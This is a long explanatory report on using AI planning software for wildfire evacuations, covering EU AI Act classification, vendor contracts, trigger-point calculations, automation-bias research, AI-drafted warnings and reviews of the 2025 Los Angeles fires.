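An agency shouldn't correct racial inequality by putting race into the weights, because American courts apply their strictest test to government decisions that treat people differently by race. It can instead base the weights on car ownership, mobility or the time a household needs to leave, and then check whether the plan exposes one racial group to more danger than another.

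### Whether the EU AI Act applies

The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Evacuation software could fall under two entries in its list, one for programs that dispatch emergency first response services or set priorities for dispatching them, and one for safety components in the management and operation of road traffic.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of both. Applying them to the parts of an evacuation system suggests the following.

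| What the program does | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts how a fire will spread | Not high-risk | It doesn't decide where to send anyone |
| Recommends where to send crews during a fire | High-risk | It sets priorities for first response services |
| Interprets weather risks before a probable emergency, for a commander to assess | Exempt | It only prepares for someone else's assessment |
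| Adjusts traffic lights for a road authority that the state has designated as critical | High-risk | It directly affects road safety |
| Analyses traffic flow without triggering any change | Not high-risk | It has no direct safety function |
| Recommends which zone should leave first | Unclear | It directs residents, not responders |

The last row describes the central task of an evacuation planner, and there are arguments both for and against the text covering it. Residents driving their own cars are not a first response service, so a program that only ranks zones may fall outside the text. But the Commission's draft suggests that first response services may include organisations that provide evacuations, and in practice the order of zones also determines where the police and buses have to go. If the same product assigns those vehicles, it is very likely high-risk, and according to the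 law firm Gowling WLG, a company can't avoid this by splitting connected functions into modules.

A program that only ranks zones could therefore be exempt from duties that apply to a program that sends out one ambulance, even though the ranking may affect thousands more people.

Having a commander approve each action is unlikely to change the classification. A wildfire system that clearly recommends how to allocate staff counts as high-risk under the draft, even though people still make the decision. Arthur Cox, another law firm, concludes in a note on Mondaq that human involvement has no effect on high-risk status. The exemption for preparatory tools complicates this, because in the Commission's example human analysts and a commander confirm the result. The exempt tool seems to differ in that it supplies background before an emergency, while the wildfire system gives a definite recommendation.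 A vendor whose system recommends an evacuation sequence during a fire would have trouble claiming the exemption.

The traffic entry will rarely apply, because it covers only road authorities and operators of traffic systems that a member state has identified as critical entities. This excludes most fire services and town halls. Which entry a system falls under also affects its users' duties. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk dispatch system, but not before they use a system listed only under critical infrastructure.

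All of this could change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledge that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The duties also do not apply yet. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, moved the start date for the listed uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives August 2030 as the date by which systems intended for public authorities must comply. Because that later date matters for systems already in use, an authority that installs one before December 2027 could use it for several fire seasons before the duties apply.

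Annex IV of the Act requires the provider's technical documentation to state what the system optimises for and how much the different parameters matter. Regulators can demand that documentation, but residents have no general right to see it. A company could also comply in full even if nobody accountable to residents chose the objective.

### How California courts have reviewed evacuation models

California courts have examined evacuation modelling mainly in disputes over new housing and resorts. State environmental law requires a public agency to study a project's effects before approving it. Since 2018, the study has had to cover wildfire evacuation if the project is in a fire-prone area. Fehr & Peers' *California Courts Raise Bar on Wildfire Evacuation Planning* (2025) describes three rulings.

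In 2021 an appeal court found that Placer County had underestimated evacuation times because it misunderstood how officials would control traffic in an emergency. In 2024 another appeal court found that Lake County should have analysed how traffic from the Guenoc Valley development could slow the evacuation of people who already lived nearby. A ruling against Sonoma County the same year required evacuation studies to draw on wildfire experts, account for future development, and document every assumption and parameter so that the public could comment.

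The Sonoma ruling is the most useful here, because the compliance rate and the weights are parameters too. It came from a trial court, though, so it doesn't bind other judges. All three cases also concern decisions that took months, and a court would probably give an official much more latitude over an order issued during a fire. None involved the objective of an evacuation optimiser.

Fehr & Peers, a transport consultancy that sells dynamic traffic assignment models, concludes that courts now expect them. These models follow congestion as it builds up over the day. But according to the firm's own summaries, the courts objected to missing analysis, unrealistic assumptions and poor disclosure, and a county could make all three mistakes with a dynamic model.

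### Choosing weights in public

Asking residents for weights would be a mistake. Few people could say whether a neighbour in a wheelchair should count 1.9 or 2.1 times as much as someone else, and as the transport example showed, that difference can determine which zone is left behind.

Officials can instead show residents a few plans and what would happen under each. In that example, they could ask people to choose between leaving 750 people in zone B and leaving 500 in each zone. Many might prefer the second plan, although it leaves 250 more people behind in total. No fixed weight would reliably produce that plan, but once officials know residents want it, the engineers can write it as a guaranteed minimum. If residents had chosen a weight, they might have got a plan that none of them would have picked.

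The plans should cover several fire scenarios, including one at night and one that closes the main road. Residents should see the plans first without place names and then on a real map. The board should know before it votes whether residents change their minds once they can find their own street.

An evening meeting at town hall will attract homeowners with cars and free time. To hear from others, officials have to go to nursing homes, trailer parks, day centres and places of worship, bring interpreters and pay people for their time. Suppose 10 percent of a town's households have no car, but only three of the 100 people at a meeting come from such a household. Those three people's answers would barely affect the average. It is better to hold a separate session for people without cars and report its result on its own, even if the board then decides against what they favoured.

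The board should vote in public well before the fire season. Its decision could fit on one page, with the objective in plain words, the guaranteed minimum, the plans it rejected and the reasons. The board should also set a date when the decision expires unless renewed, and require an earlier review after any large evacuation. Without an expiry date, settings from a pilot project can easily stay in place for a decade. The commander's instructions should separately cover who may depart from the adopted objective during a fire.

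#### Cases of public participation

The closest American precedent for choosing weights in this way is the weighted score that the United States began using in March 2023 to rank candidates for lung transplants. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules, had invited patients, donor families and clinicians to compare aims such as medical urgency and survival after the operation. It used their answers as one input and tested possible weights in simulations before choosing the final score. Within months, monitoring showed that candidates with blood type O were at a disadvantage, and the network changed the formula that September. Neither the consultation nor the simulations had prevented the problem, so the early monitoring mattered at least as much as the consultation.

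In 2017 Boston's public schools used an algorithm from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to plan new start times. The district had surveyed families about their general preferences, but most learned what the plan meant for their own school only when the district announced it that December. Parents protested, and the district dropped the plan within weeks. The comparison with evacuation is imperfect, because every Boston family could see what it would lose as soon as the plan was announced, while nobody knows in advance where a fire will start.

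In the Los Angeles case, a court order brought affected residents into evacuation planning. JURIST's *Federal judge rules LA emergency evacuation program discriminates against disabled people* (2011) reports that the city had three weeks to meet the plaintiffs and start working on a better plan. In November 2011 the court ordered the city to hire independent experts, finish revising all its emergency plans within three years and report regularly on progress, according to *City Of Los Angeles Ordered To Hire Experts to Revise Emergency Plans* (2011) by Disability Rights Advocates, which helped represent the plaintiffs.

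The county reached a separate settlement that included a monitor and a way to resolve disputes. The court approved it in 2013 and supervised it until November 2018, nearly ten years after the case began. The documents changed, but neither a revised plan nor the end of court supervision shows whether disabled residents would get out faster.

### Three objections

Residents can judge the trade-offs in an evacuation plan as well as anyone, provided experts describe the options honestly. Many emergency managers will object that residents don't know enough. That is true of fire behaviour and traffic flow, and nobody should put those to a vote. But training in traffic modelling doesn't make an engineer better qualified to decide whether protecting 250 people in one zone is worth exposing 500 in another.

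Describing the options honestly is difficult because the wording can change people's choices. In an experiment published in 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease. When they described the outcomes as lives saved, 72 percent chose the response with a certain result. When they described the same outcomes as deaths, 22 percent did. Officials could use wording in the same way to get the answer they wanted. For every plan, officials should therefore give both the number of people who get out and the number who don't, and let someone outside the agency check the materials.

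A more serious danger is that a majority will sacrifice a minority. In the transport example, zone A has twice as many people as zone B. If everyone voted for their own zone, A would win and 750 people in B would be left behind. Some outcomes should therefore not be decided by vote. Disability law already rules out plans that make no provision for disabled people, and a legislature could add a minimum level of protection for every group, which a local board could raise but not lower.

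A minimum set by the legislature won't protect a group that nobody has thought to list, and the legislature also answers to a majority. But leaving the choice to officials offers no better guarantee. The officials who wrote the Los Angeles plan left out disabled people, even though no majority had voted to do so.

Publishing the objective gives opponents something to sue over, and even a weak lawsuit takes money and time. But secrecy offers little protection. The Los Angeles advocates got the plan through records requests, and the city lost because of what was missing from it. The county's settlement alone included $1,225,000 for the plaintiffs' lawyers. A published objective with reasons at least gives a court some evidence that the agency considered the people affected.

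American governments also have broad immunity for many judgements they make in an emergency. This immunity varies in extent by state, and it did not protect Los Angeles from a claim under federal disability law.

Publication can also disrupt the evacuation itself. If the residents of zone A learn that they will always leave last, some will leave before the evacuation order and fill the road that zone B needs. An agency can limit this by publishing the rule for deciding which zones leave first instead of a fixed sequence, since the sequence depends on where the fire starts. It should never publish the register of people who need help, because that would help burglars choose which houses to target.

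### What the contract should require

If an agency buys a planning program without the right to change its objective, the vendor chooses the objective, even if the agency's board votes for a different one. The agency's best chance to get that right is in the purchase contract, because the vendor has more reason to agree before the sale than after it.

The vendor should disclose in writing what the program minimises or maximises, every constraint and weight, the compliance rates it assumes, and the default for each setting that can change a recommendation. If the vendor objects that this would reveal trade secrets, the agency can answer that it is asking for the program's objectives and assumptions, not the method the code uses to find a solution. The contract should also let the agency make these disclosures public so that the board can debate them.

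The agency should be able to change the objective's weights and add a guaranteed minimum itself, without paying for a new version or waiting for the vendor's engineers. The vendor should give notice before any update that could change a recommendation, and run a fixed set of simulated fires before and after it. Ladris is still refining Prime, for example, so a setting that a board approves in May could produce a different evacuation sequence by September.

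For each recommendation, the log should keep the forecast, the data on residents, the software version, the settings, the recommended plan and the closest alternatives. It should also record what the commander did and when. The agency should own the log and be able to read it after the contract ends. If only the vendor can open the log, the vendor controls the evidence in a review of its own product.

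Outside testers need access to the program and permission to publish what they find, including bad results. They should replay past fires, compare the recommended plans with what commanders did, and check which groups each plan leaves exposed. A vendor can reasonably ask for time to correct errors before publication, but not for a veto.

The European Commission notes in its draft guidelines that operators of critical infrastructure may write compliance with the AI Act into their contracts, and that some buyers choose systems that meet the high-risk requirements even where the law may not require it. An American agency could likewise ask for the documentation described in Annex IV of the Act.

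Many local agencies have too few staff to negotiate any of this alone. A state could negotiate one contract for all its counties and let each county set its own weights. The state would also have more bargaining power, since a vendor can more easily do without a small county's business than a whole state's.

Before signing a contract, even a small agency can test the program by giving the vendor the example of two zones on one road, in which vehicles still in a zone when the fire arrives can drive out later, and asking which zone should leave first. Sending zone A first exposes twice as many vehicles as sending zone B first, so if the program recommends A, it isn't minimising the number exposed, whatever the vendor has claimed. If it recommends B, the agency should swap the zones' names and run the test again, in case the program rated both orders equally and chose between them by name.

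## Dividing the decision between the software and the commander

Once a board has adopted an objective, the agency still has to decide how much of the work to give the software during an evacuation. The software can inform the commander, recommend an action, act unless someone stops it, or act alone.

| Arrangement | Time saved | Errors it invites | Who should answer for the result | Use for wildfire evacuation orders |
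|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Little, because the commander still has to compare plans | Missing a detail on a crowded map | The commander | Common |
| Recommends | The minutes spent comparing plans | Approving bad advice or rejecting good advice | The commander for the order, the agency for the objective, the vendor for faults in the program | Just beginning, with Ladris Prime |
| Acts unless stopped | The wait for approval, less the time allowed for a veto | Nobody checks in time | The agency that switched it on | Only proposed |
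| Acts alone | All the time people would take | A false alarm reaches everyone before anyone can step in | The agency and the officials who approved the rule | Only proposed |

The ShakeAlert system on the US West Coast already sends earthquake warnings to phones without waiting for a person to approve them, because the shaking may be seconds away. A false earthquake alarm makes most people take cover briefly, whereas a false evacuation order can kill people. A wildfire also usually leaves at least a minute for someone to check the order.

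That minute is also short compared with other delays. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, gave Swedish ambulance dispatchers a tool that marked which of several waiting patients most needed the next ambulance. The median time from selecting the patients to sending the ambulance fell from 202 seconds to 96, although the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. If a commander also took 96 seconds to approve a recommendation, about 27 fewer vehicles would get out on a road that carries 1,000 an hour. If an alert took 25 minutes to issue, more than 400 fewer would get out, so an agency that wants to save time should start by issuing alerts faster.

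An agency can prepare for times when nobody can reach the commander by naming a deputy and automating only steps that are easy to undo, such as calling in bus drivers or drafting the alert. This is safer than letting the program act after five minutes without an answer, because a fire that cut off the commander's phone could also block her veto.

### How to set a trigger point

With a trigger point, officials make much of the decision before the fire starts. In *WUI Fire Evacuation and Sheltering Considerations*, Maranghides and Link (2025) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out a method for communities of up to about 30,000 people in the wildland-urban interface (WUI), where houses meet or mix with wild vegetation. They report that commanders have had little or no standard guidance on setting trigger points and have relied mostly on experience.

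The method compares the time people need with the time the fire allows. The time needed runs from the first sight of the fire until the last person is safe. It includes assessing the situation, deciding, sending the alert and evacuating. The distance at which officials must act is then

$$d = v \times t$$

where $v$ is the fastest speed at which they expect the fire to spread and $t$ is the time needed. A community that needs two hours and faces a fire moving at 4 miles an hour has to act when the fire is 8 miles away.

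In a more detailed example, clearing a zone takes 90 minutes, issuing the alert takes 25, and the agency wants a safety margin of 30:

$$90 + 25 + 30 = 145 \text{ minutes}$$

The commander therefore has to decide on the order while the fire is still 145 minutes away, or about 9.7 miles at 4 miles an hour. If crews need 15 minutes to report and confirm the fire's position, the trigger point moves out to 160 minutes.

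The answer depends heavily on the fire's assumed speed. The table shows what would happen if officials fixed the trigger point at 9.7 miles and the fire then moved at a different speed, assuming vehicles leave at a steady rate throughout the 90 minutes.

| Fire speed, miles an hour | Minutes until the fire arrives | Minutes left after the alert | Share of vehicles exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 290 | 265 | None |
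| 4 | 145 | 120 | None |
| 5 | 116 | 91 | None |
| 6 | 97 | 72 | One fifth |

The half-hour margin covers a fire that spreads about 25% faster than expected, but not one that spreads 50% faster. Clearance time can also change. If roadworks closed two of a town's six outbound lanes, it could rise from 90 minutes to 135, and the trigger point would have to move from 145 minutes to 190.

#### NIST's three zones

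Maranghides and Link draw three areas around a community to describe where the fire is. These differ from evacuation zones, which describe where people live. A fire in the outer Green Zone leaves enough time to evacuate everyone, but a fire in the Red Zone may not. A fire in the small Purple Zone next to the community threatens only part of it, but almost immediately. Some communities won't need a Purple Zone.

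Planners use drills, past evacuations and traffic models to estimate how long an evacuation would take, then multiply that time by the worst expected fire speed to find the boundary between Green and Red. They then decide how to handle fires that start inside the Red Zone. If some of those would affect only a few streets, planners can add a Purple Zone and a partial evacuation. The boundaries will rarely be circles, because wind, slope and vegetation differ on each side of a town. Officials can move a boundary to a nearby ridge or road that a firefighter can recognise.

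The 2018 Camp Fire shows why the Red Zone needs its own plan. The fire covered the 7 miles to Paradise in about an hour and a half, while evacuating the town took at least four hours. At that speed, the zone's boundary would have been about 18 miles from town. The fire started far inside it, so even an order given at ignition would have come too late for a full evacuation. For such fires, Maranghides and Link recommend preparing refuges within the community, such as large open areas with little to burn, and clearing vegetation along the roads out. They warn that the simpler refuges don't guarantee safety.

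Researchers have developed more elaborate methods. In 2005, Thomas Cova and colleagues introduced WUIVAC, a model that works backwards from a community to find where a fire would be a given number of minutes away. Dapeng Li then linked fire and traffic simulations to set trigger points for Julian, a Californian community of about 1,500 people (*When to evacuate residents during a wildfire*, 2018). A newer model, k-PERIL, varies the weather and other inputs to produce a range of boundaries instead of one. Maranghides and Link wrote in March 2025 that communities had not yet used this approach, so the evidence for it comes from simulations.

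#### What officials can decide beforehand

Some numbers used to set a trigger point are value judgements. With a margin of 60 minutes instead of 30, the trigger point in the example would be 11.7 miles out, far enough to protect everyone from a fire moving at 6 miles an hour. But more fires would cross that line and never reach the town. A fire that veers 15 degrees off course will be about half a mile to one side after 2 miles, and 2.7 miles after 10. The wider margin therefore gives more protection but causes more false alarms, and a board can debate that trade-off in public without knowing anything about fire behaviour.

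The board can also give some people an earlier trigger point. If residents who need a wheelchair van take three hours to leave, their evacuation order has to go out when the fire is 235 minutes away. For a nursing home where moving is especially dangerous, the same early trigger could start preparations, with the decision to move made later.

The commander then only has to judge whether the fire has crossed the ridge. She doesn't have to weigh one neighbourhood against another while the radio is busy. Officials should word the condition carefully, because embers can start new fires miles ahead of the main one, as they did west of Paradise. "Any fire inside the line" is safer than "the fire front reaches the line".

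A fixed rule can be wrong for a fire nobody imagined. Maranghides and Link say in one passage that an approaching fire "will initiate" a full evacuation and in another that officials should consider one. An agency needs to decide which of these its own rule requires. A reasonable rule would let the commander order people out before the trigger point whenever she sees a reason, but require her to record her reason if she waits past it. Maranghides and Link suggest defining in advance the few cases in which crews are so likely to contain a fire that officials may hold off.

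### Whether human approval is a safeguard

Vendors and agencies often present human approval as protection against bad advice. It improves decisions only if the person catches more mistakes than she introduces:

$$w \times c > (1 - w) \times r$$

Here $w$ is the share of recommendations that are wrong, $c$ is the share of wrong ones that the commander corrects, and $r$ is the share of good ones that she replaces with something worse. If 10 percent are wrong, and she corrects half of them but spoils one good recommendation in ten, she fixes five decisions in every 100 and ruins nine. She could still save lives overall if the five errors she corrects would have killed more people than the nine she introduces.

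#### People who ignore good advice

The Swedish trial resembles this problem because dispatchers had to decide who got scarce help first. Spangler and colleagues randomised 1,245 situations in which several low-priority patients were waiting for one ambulance. They counted a decision as correct if the ambulance went to the patient who turned out to be sickest when crews measured vital signs. Dispatchers were right 68.3 percent of the time with the tool and 62.5 percent without it. Choosing at random would have been right 55.7 percent of the time.

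Dispatchers followed the tool 80.9 percent of the time. If they had always followed it, they would have been right in 72.2 percent of cases, according to a calculation the researchers added later. On average, then, overriding the tool made decisions slightly worse. However, Spangler and colleagues warn that the trial's main result can gain or lose statistical significance depending on the random numbers used to fill gaps in the data.

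Before consulting the tool, the dispatchers also excluded cases in which a fact outside its data mattered, such as a patient lying outdoors in the cold. A commander may likewise add more by recognising when the program lacks an important fact than by second-guessing its arithmetic.

In a Danish trial, software alerts made no clear difference to how often emergency dispatchers recognised cardiac arrests. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested a program that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted dispatchers when it detected a possible cardiac arrest. Across all the calls it processed, the program detected 85 percent of cardiac arrests and dispatchers detected 77.5 percent. But among the 654 confirmed cases in the trial, dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 93.1 percent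 and those who didn't see it recognised 90.5 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 22 cases, the alert was correct but the dispatcher still missed the cardiac arrest.

The dispatchers had some reason to be sceptical, because more than four in five of the program's alerts were false. Commanders would probably also learn to ignore an evacuation program that recommended an order at the slightest sign of smoke.

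#### People who follow bad advice

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings* describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judged which patients were heading for an emergency. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60 percent. When the predictions were most wrong, performance fell by more than 100 percent on the researchers' measure, even though the screen also showed data that contradicted them. Showing a commander the evidence therefore doesn't guarantee that she will use it to reject a wrong recommendation.

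Time pressure may make such mistakes worse. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), pathologists corrected 29 of their errors after seeing AI advice but abandoned 38 judgements that had been right. They did not abandon correct judgements more often when time was short, but the resulting answers were further from the truth, by an average of 27.8 on the study's scale, compared with 19.4 without time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports the same pattern and adds that AI support seemed to reduce the general harm from time pressure. The comparison rests on a few dozen mistakes, and the pathologists were not in an emergency.

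Some of the most alarming results come from people with little expertise in the task. In an experiment at the University of California, Merced (*Study*, 2024), about two thirds of participants changed their minds in simulated life-or-death decisions when a robot disagreed with them. The researchers had warned them that the robot could be wrong, and its advice was random. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found over-reliance on automated advice and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing something close to their real work found much weaker over-reliance, or none.

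So a trained commander would probably do better than the Merced volunteers. But hospital experts see similar cases every day, while a commander may face one large evacuation in a career. None of these experiments tested commanders with a recommended evacuation sequence.

An agency can test for itself whether a commander's approval works as a safeguard. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) gave participants 12 trauma cases, some with no AI support, some with AI-organised information, and some with that information plus recommendations, a quarter of which were deliberately wrong. An agency could do the same with simulated fires and count how many bad recommendations its commanders approve and how many good ones they reject. Until it has those numbers, it should treat approval mainly as a way of making someone accountable, and rely on hard constraints and independent testing to catch errors.

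### What the commander needs to see

A screen that says only "evacuate zone B first" gives the commander nothing to check. In the earlier example of two zones on one road, with a possible change in the wind, she could see this instead:

| | B first (recommended) | A first (leading alternative) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed if the forecast holds | 500 vehicles, all in A | 1,000 vehicles, all in B |
| Exposed if the wind shifts | 2,000 vehicles, all in A | 1,000 vehicles, all in A |
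| Better on average if the chance of a shift is | Below one third | Above one third |

The table shows who would be worse off under each plan and what would have to be true for the alternative to be better. A commander who hears from a lookout that the wind is turning can check that report against those conditions. A general confidence score may be less useful. In the Swedish trial, a coloured marker showed whether the tool's confidence was high or low. Its advice was right 78.5 percent of the time when confidence was high and 67.4 percent when it was low, but dispatchers followed it almost equally often, 81.7 and 80.3 percent of the time.

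The screen should also list what is missing from the data and how old the rest is. The data may not include a fallen tree, a school bus on its way in, residents who have already left, or people who are not on the register. A short list written for the particular fire is better than a standard disclaimer, which people soon stop reading.

Rejecting a plan should take no more effort than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when correcting it took extra work. If approving a plan takes one tap and rejecting it means going through six menus, a tired commander will tend to approve it.

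The program could also offer a short list of acceptable plans. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) tested this idea in a game where people fought a wildfire on a grid, and they made better decisions when an AI limited their choice of actions. For an evacuation, the program could rule out every sequence that breaks the guaranteed minimum and let the commander choose among the best of the rest.

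### Warnings written by software

Once the commander has chosen a plan, someone has to tell the public, and a language model can draft the message in seconds. But an approver who can't judge the draft may miss its errors, as happened with the Alabama emergency manager's inaccurate hurricane graphic. The chatbot had drawn a "sting jet", a narrow band of violent wind, threatening the coast. The manager had both requested and approved the graphic, and a meteorologist spotted the problem only after he published it.

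According to Grist, most emergency agencies don't permit staff to use generative AI, but experts believe many do so anyway. EM1, the company whose model rewrote the New Mexico flood alert, has contracts with about 100 agencies and school districts, none of which uses the model to automate extreme-weather alerts. Rob Dale, who runs emergency management in Ingham County, Michigan, has drafted practice alerts with AI and would let it write a real one, but wants to control when the alert goes out.

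Controlled comparisons have mostly measured what people think of a message. Texas Connect (2025) reports that, in a University of Texas at Austin study, AI-generated emergency messages caused more concern than human-written ones and often seemed more credible. The human-written messages made people feel safer, but the researchers regard some concern as useful because people who feel safe may not prepare. However, a false message can also be worrying and credible, so the sting jet graphic might have scored well on these measures.

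People's trust in a warning also depends on who appears to have sent it. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments with 599 people in China, who trusted warnings from the government more than warnings from an AI. Trust was higher still when both gave the same message. This suggests that an agency should send the alert under its own name and take responsibility for it, whether or not an AI drafted it. The results may not hold in places where people trust the government less.

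A template may do much of what a language model can do, with less risk. *The Complete Message is the Best Message* (Sutton, Olson and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary alerts with messages built from a standard set of phrases called the Warning Lexicon. People understood and believed the standardised messages more, and felt more able to act on them. A template also works without an internet connection and can't invent a weather event. A language model's main advantages are that it can translate and can handle situations that no template covers. An agency can have a person check the most common translations before the fire season.

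Either way, the text should say exactly what to do. Sutton (2025) testified that many people can't tell whether "evacuation warning" or "evacuation order" means they should leave now. Jargon also makes a draft harder to check. Snair, Miller and Erwin, in *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, show an invented alert about an ammonia leak that tells residents to "initiate SIP protocols", meaning shelter in place. If a model misread the abbreviation and told residents to leave, the new alert would be clear and well written, but following it could be fatal. Whoever approves a draft should therefore first compare the place, the action and the time with the commander's decision.

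### When the system fails or neighbours disagree

A fire can destroy the power lines and phone masts that the software needs. Maranghides and Link recommend planning for the loss of power, internet and phones, and for having to evacuate the emergency operations centre. During the Camp Fire, the Paradise police had to evacuate their dispatch centre.

Trigger points work on paper, so a lookout who can see the ridge and has a radio doesn't need a server. Each field supervisor should carry a list of the trigger points, the zones they apply to and the prepared text of each alert. The plan should also name who may order a zone to evacuate, within the limits of state law, if nobody can reach the commander for ten minutes. Sirens, loudspeakers and door-knocking can then replace the phone alert, but they take longer, so the trigger points in the paper version need to allow more time.

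Software can also go down. In the Copenhagen trial, the program was down for about a quarter of the emergency calls. An evacuation screen must show "no recommendation" differently from "no need to evacuate", or a crashed program will seem reassuring.

Old data is harder to notice than a blank screen. A fire moving at 4 miles an hour may be 1.3 miles closer than the map shows if its position is 20 minutes old. The program should display the time of each observation and assume that the fire has kept moving at its fastest expected speed. When the data is older than a limit set in advance, the program should stop ranking plans and direct the commander to the printed trigger points.

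The agency also needs a way to correct a mistaken alert, such as the one sent during the Kenneth Fire in Los Angeles in January 2025. *Are we safe yet* tested follow-up messages with 815 residents of Portland, Oregon, in scenarios that included a wildfire. A follow-up reduced fear and anger and made the agency seem more credible than sending nothing more did. Many real follow-ups say only that an alert has expired or been cancelled, so people have to guess whether the danger has passed and what they may now do.

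Neighbouring jurisdictions may also give conflicting instructions. Grist reported that in 2016 one Californian county issued a "voluntary" evacuation and an adjacent county a "mandatory" one for the same wildfire. Separate planning programs could make such conflicts more common, since each may have its own forecast, objective and trigger points.

Part of the problem is that agencies can't see each other's zones. In February, Ladris (2026) announced a free data format to fill the blank spots on maps that cross county lines, and says that counties in the western United States have begun to adopt it. Each agency keeps control of its own zones, which makes sharing easier to accept but means that a shared map can reveal a disagreement without settling it.

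Shared roads are a more dangerous source of conflict. Imagine two counties that each have 1,000 vehicles to send down the same highway, which carries 1,000 an hour. Each county's program leaves out the other county's traffic and forecasts a clearance time of one hour. With the fire 90 minutes away, both plans look safe. If both counties order people out now, the evacuation takes two hours, and 500 vehicles are still in the evacuation area when the fire arrives. Something similar happened around Paradise, where 17 lanes of traffic had to merge into seven and the queue reached from the city of Chico back into the burning town.

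Neighbouring counties should therefore agree on the wording of their alerts, exchange their trigger points, and run joint simulations before the fire season. Near the border, they could both issue the stronger of two conflicting alerts until their commanders have spoken to each other. That would avoid telling people on one side of a street to leave and people on the other to wait, but it would put more cars on the road, so the counties also have to agree in advance which zones may use the shared highway first if the commanders can't reach each other.

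## Judging an evacuation afterwards: Los Angeles, January 2025

Two wildfires broke out in Los Angeles County on January 7, 2025. The Palisades Fire, near the coast, killed 12 people, and the Eaton Fire, in the foothills north of Pasadena, killed 19. Together they destroyed more than 16,000 buildings. People made all the evacuation decisions. The county used Genasys software to identify zones and send alerts, but no AI planner recommended which zones should leave or when.

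The two evacuations are still a good test case for anyone who has to judge an automated system, because four reviews of them reached different conclusions about whether officials acted too late.

### The Eaton Fire

The Eaton Fire started at about 6:15 p.m. above Altadena, a community next to Pasadena. High winds grounded all aircraft at 6:45, so commanders couldn't track the fire through the mountains, according to Los Angeles County's *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026), by the consultants Citygate Associates. The fire spread mainly east at first, and residents there generally got evacuation orders before houses caught fire.

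| Area | When fire arrived | When evacuation orders went out |
|---|---|---|
| Kinneloa Mesa | Houses burning by 8:40 p.m. | 7:26 p.m. |
| Altadena east of Lake Avenue | Houses burning by 10:50 p.m. | 7:26 to 9:00 p.m. |
| Northern Sierra Madre | Houses burning by 11:00 p.m. | 9:26 to 11:08 p.m. |
| West Altadena | First confirmed burning building at 12:55 a.m., main front after 5:00 a.m. | 3:25 a.m. for 13 zones |

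Some zones got no alert until almost 6 a.m., according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. County outlines multiple breakdowns that prevented timely evacuations* (2025). Eighteen of the 19 people who died were in West Altadena, a historically Black neighbourhood across Lake Avenue from where the fire began.

Signs of danger appeared in west Altadena hours before the first alert. A timeline reported by the Los Angeles Times shows the fire spreading west by about 9:30 p.m., and a synopsis published by Los Angeles County shows emergency calls about fire west of Lake Avenue starting at 10:50. More than three hours before the alert, sheriff's deputies were going door to door there, and paramedics saw burning buildings and embers falling "like snow" (the Los Angeles Times' *Botched Altadena evacuations, dysfunction in Pacific Palisades* (2026)).

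At 2:18 a.m., commanders heard a radio report that the fire was moving west along the foothills. They chose the zones to evacuate and passed the list to the county's emergency operations centre at about 3:00. Staff there sent the orders at 3:25. West Altadena had received no evacuation warning before that.

### The Palisades Fire

The Palisades Fire had started at about 10:30 that morning in the Pacific Palisades district of the city of Los Angeles. The city and county sent 16 evacuation alerts to phones in the area. Three zones never got one, and five others got theirs only when the fire was within half a mile or had already arrived. Seven of the fire's 12 deaths were in those eight zones, according to *Audit Finds Delayed Alerts in Palisades, Eaton Fires* (2026). A city spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that one late alert was for the zone where the fire began, so it couldn't have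 come before the fire (*More failures found in L.A.'s response to 2025 fires, per state auditors*, 2026).

That defence doesn't apply to the nearby canyons. The order for the zone around Topanga Canyon Boulevard came five minutes after the fire, and the alert for Mandeville Canyon about 27 minutes after it, according to Canyon News' *State Audit Says Palisades Fire Alerts Came Too Late*. Police also failed to set evacuation routes at first, although their own rules required them to. Some residents' only way out was Palisades Drive, which was already burning that morning.

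### Four reviews and a civil-rights investigation

The consulting firm McChrystal Group published the first review in September 2025, and Citygate published another in May 2026. The Fire Safety Research Institute, part of the non-profit UL Research Institutes, reported in October 2026, and the California State Auditor reported in December.

| Review | Who asked for it | What it examined |
|---|---|---|
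| McChrystal Group | County supervisors | The county's alert and evacuation systems in both fires |
| Citygate | County fire department | Whether commanders delayed the orders for west Altadena |
| Fire Safety Research Institute | The governor | Preparation and response by all the agencies involved |
| State Auditor | A state legislator who represents Altadena | Prevention and response by state and local agencies |

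#### McChrystal Group

McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025) found "no single point of failure" but a series of weaknesses. County policies contradicted each other about who could decide on an evacuation. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the sheriff, the fire department and the emergency-management office shared the responsibility, but the sheriff later said firefighters usually took the lead. Between 1:12 and 3:00 a.m., nobody told the emergency-management office to send any alert for the Eaton Fire, because fire commanders believed they had already covered every area at risk.

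The review also found a slow chain of communication. Commanders in the field chose the zones, a county representative relayed them, and staff elsewhere entered them into the alert system. The last step took about 25 minutes for west Altadena. According to an opinion article in Government Technology, the whole chain added at least 30 minutes to every alert.

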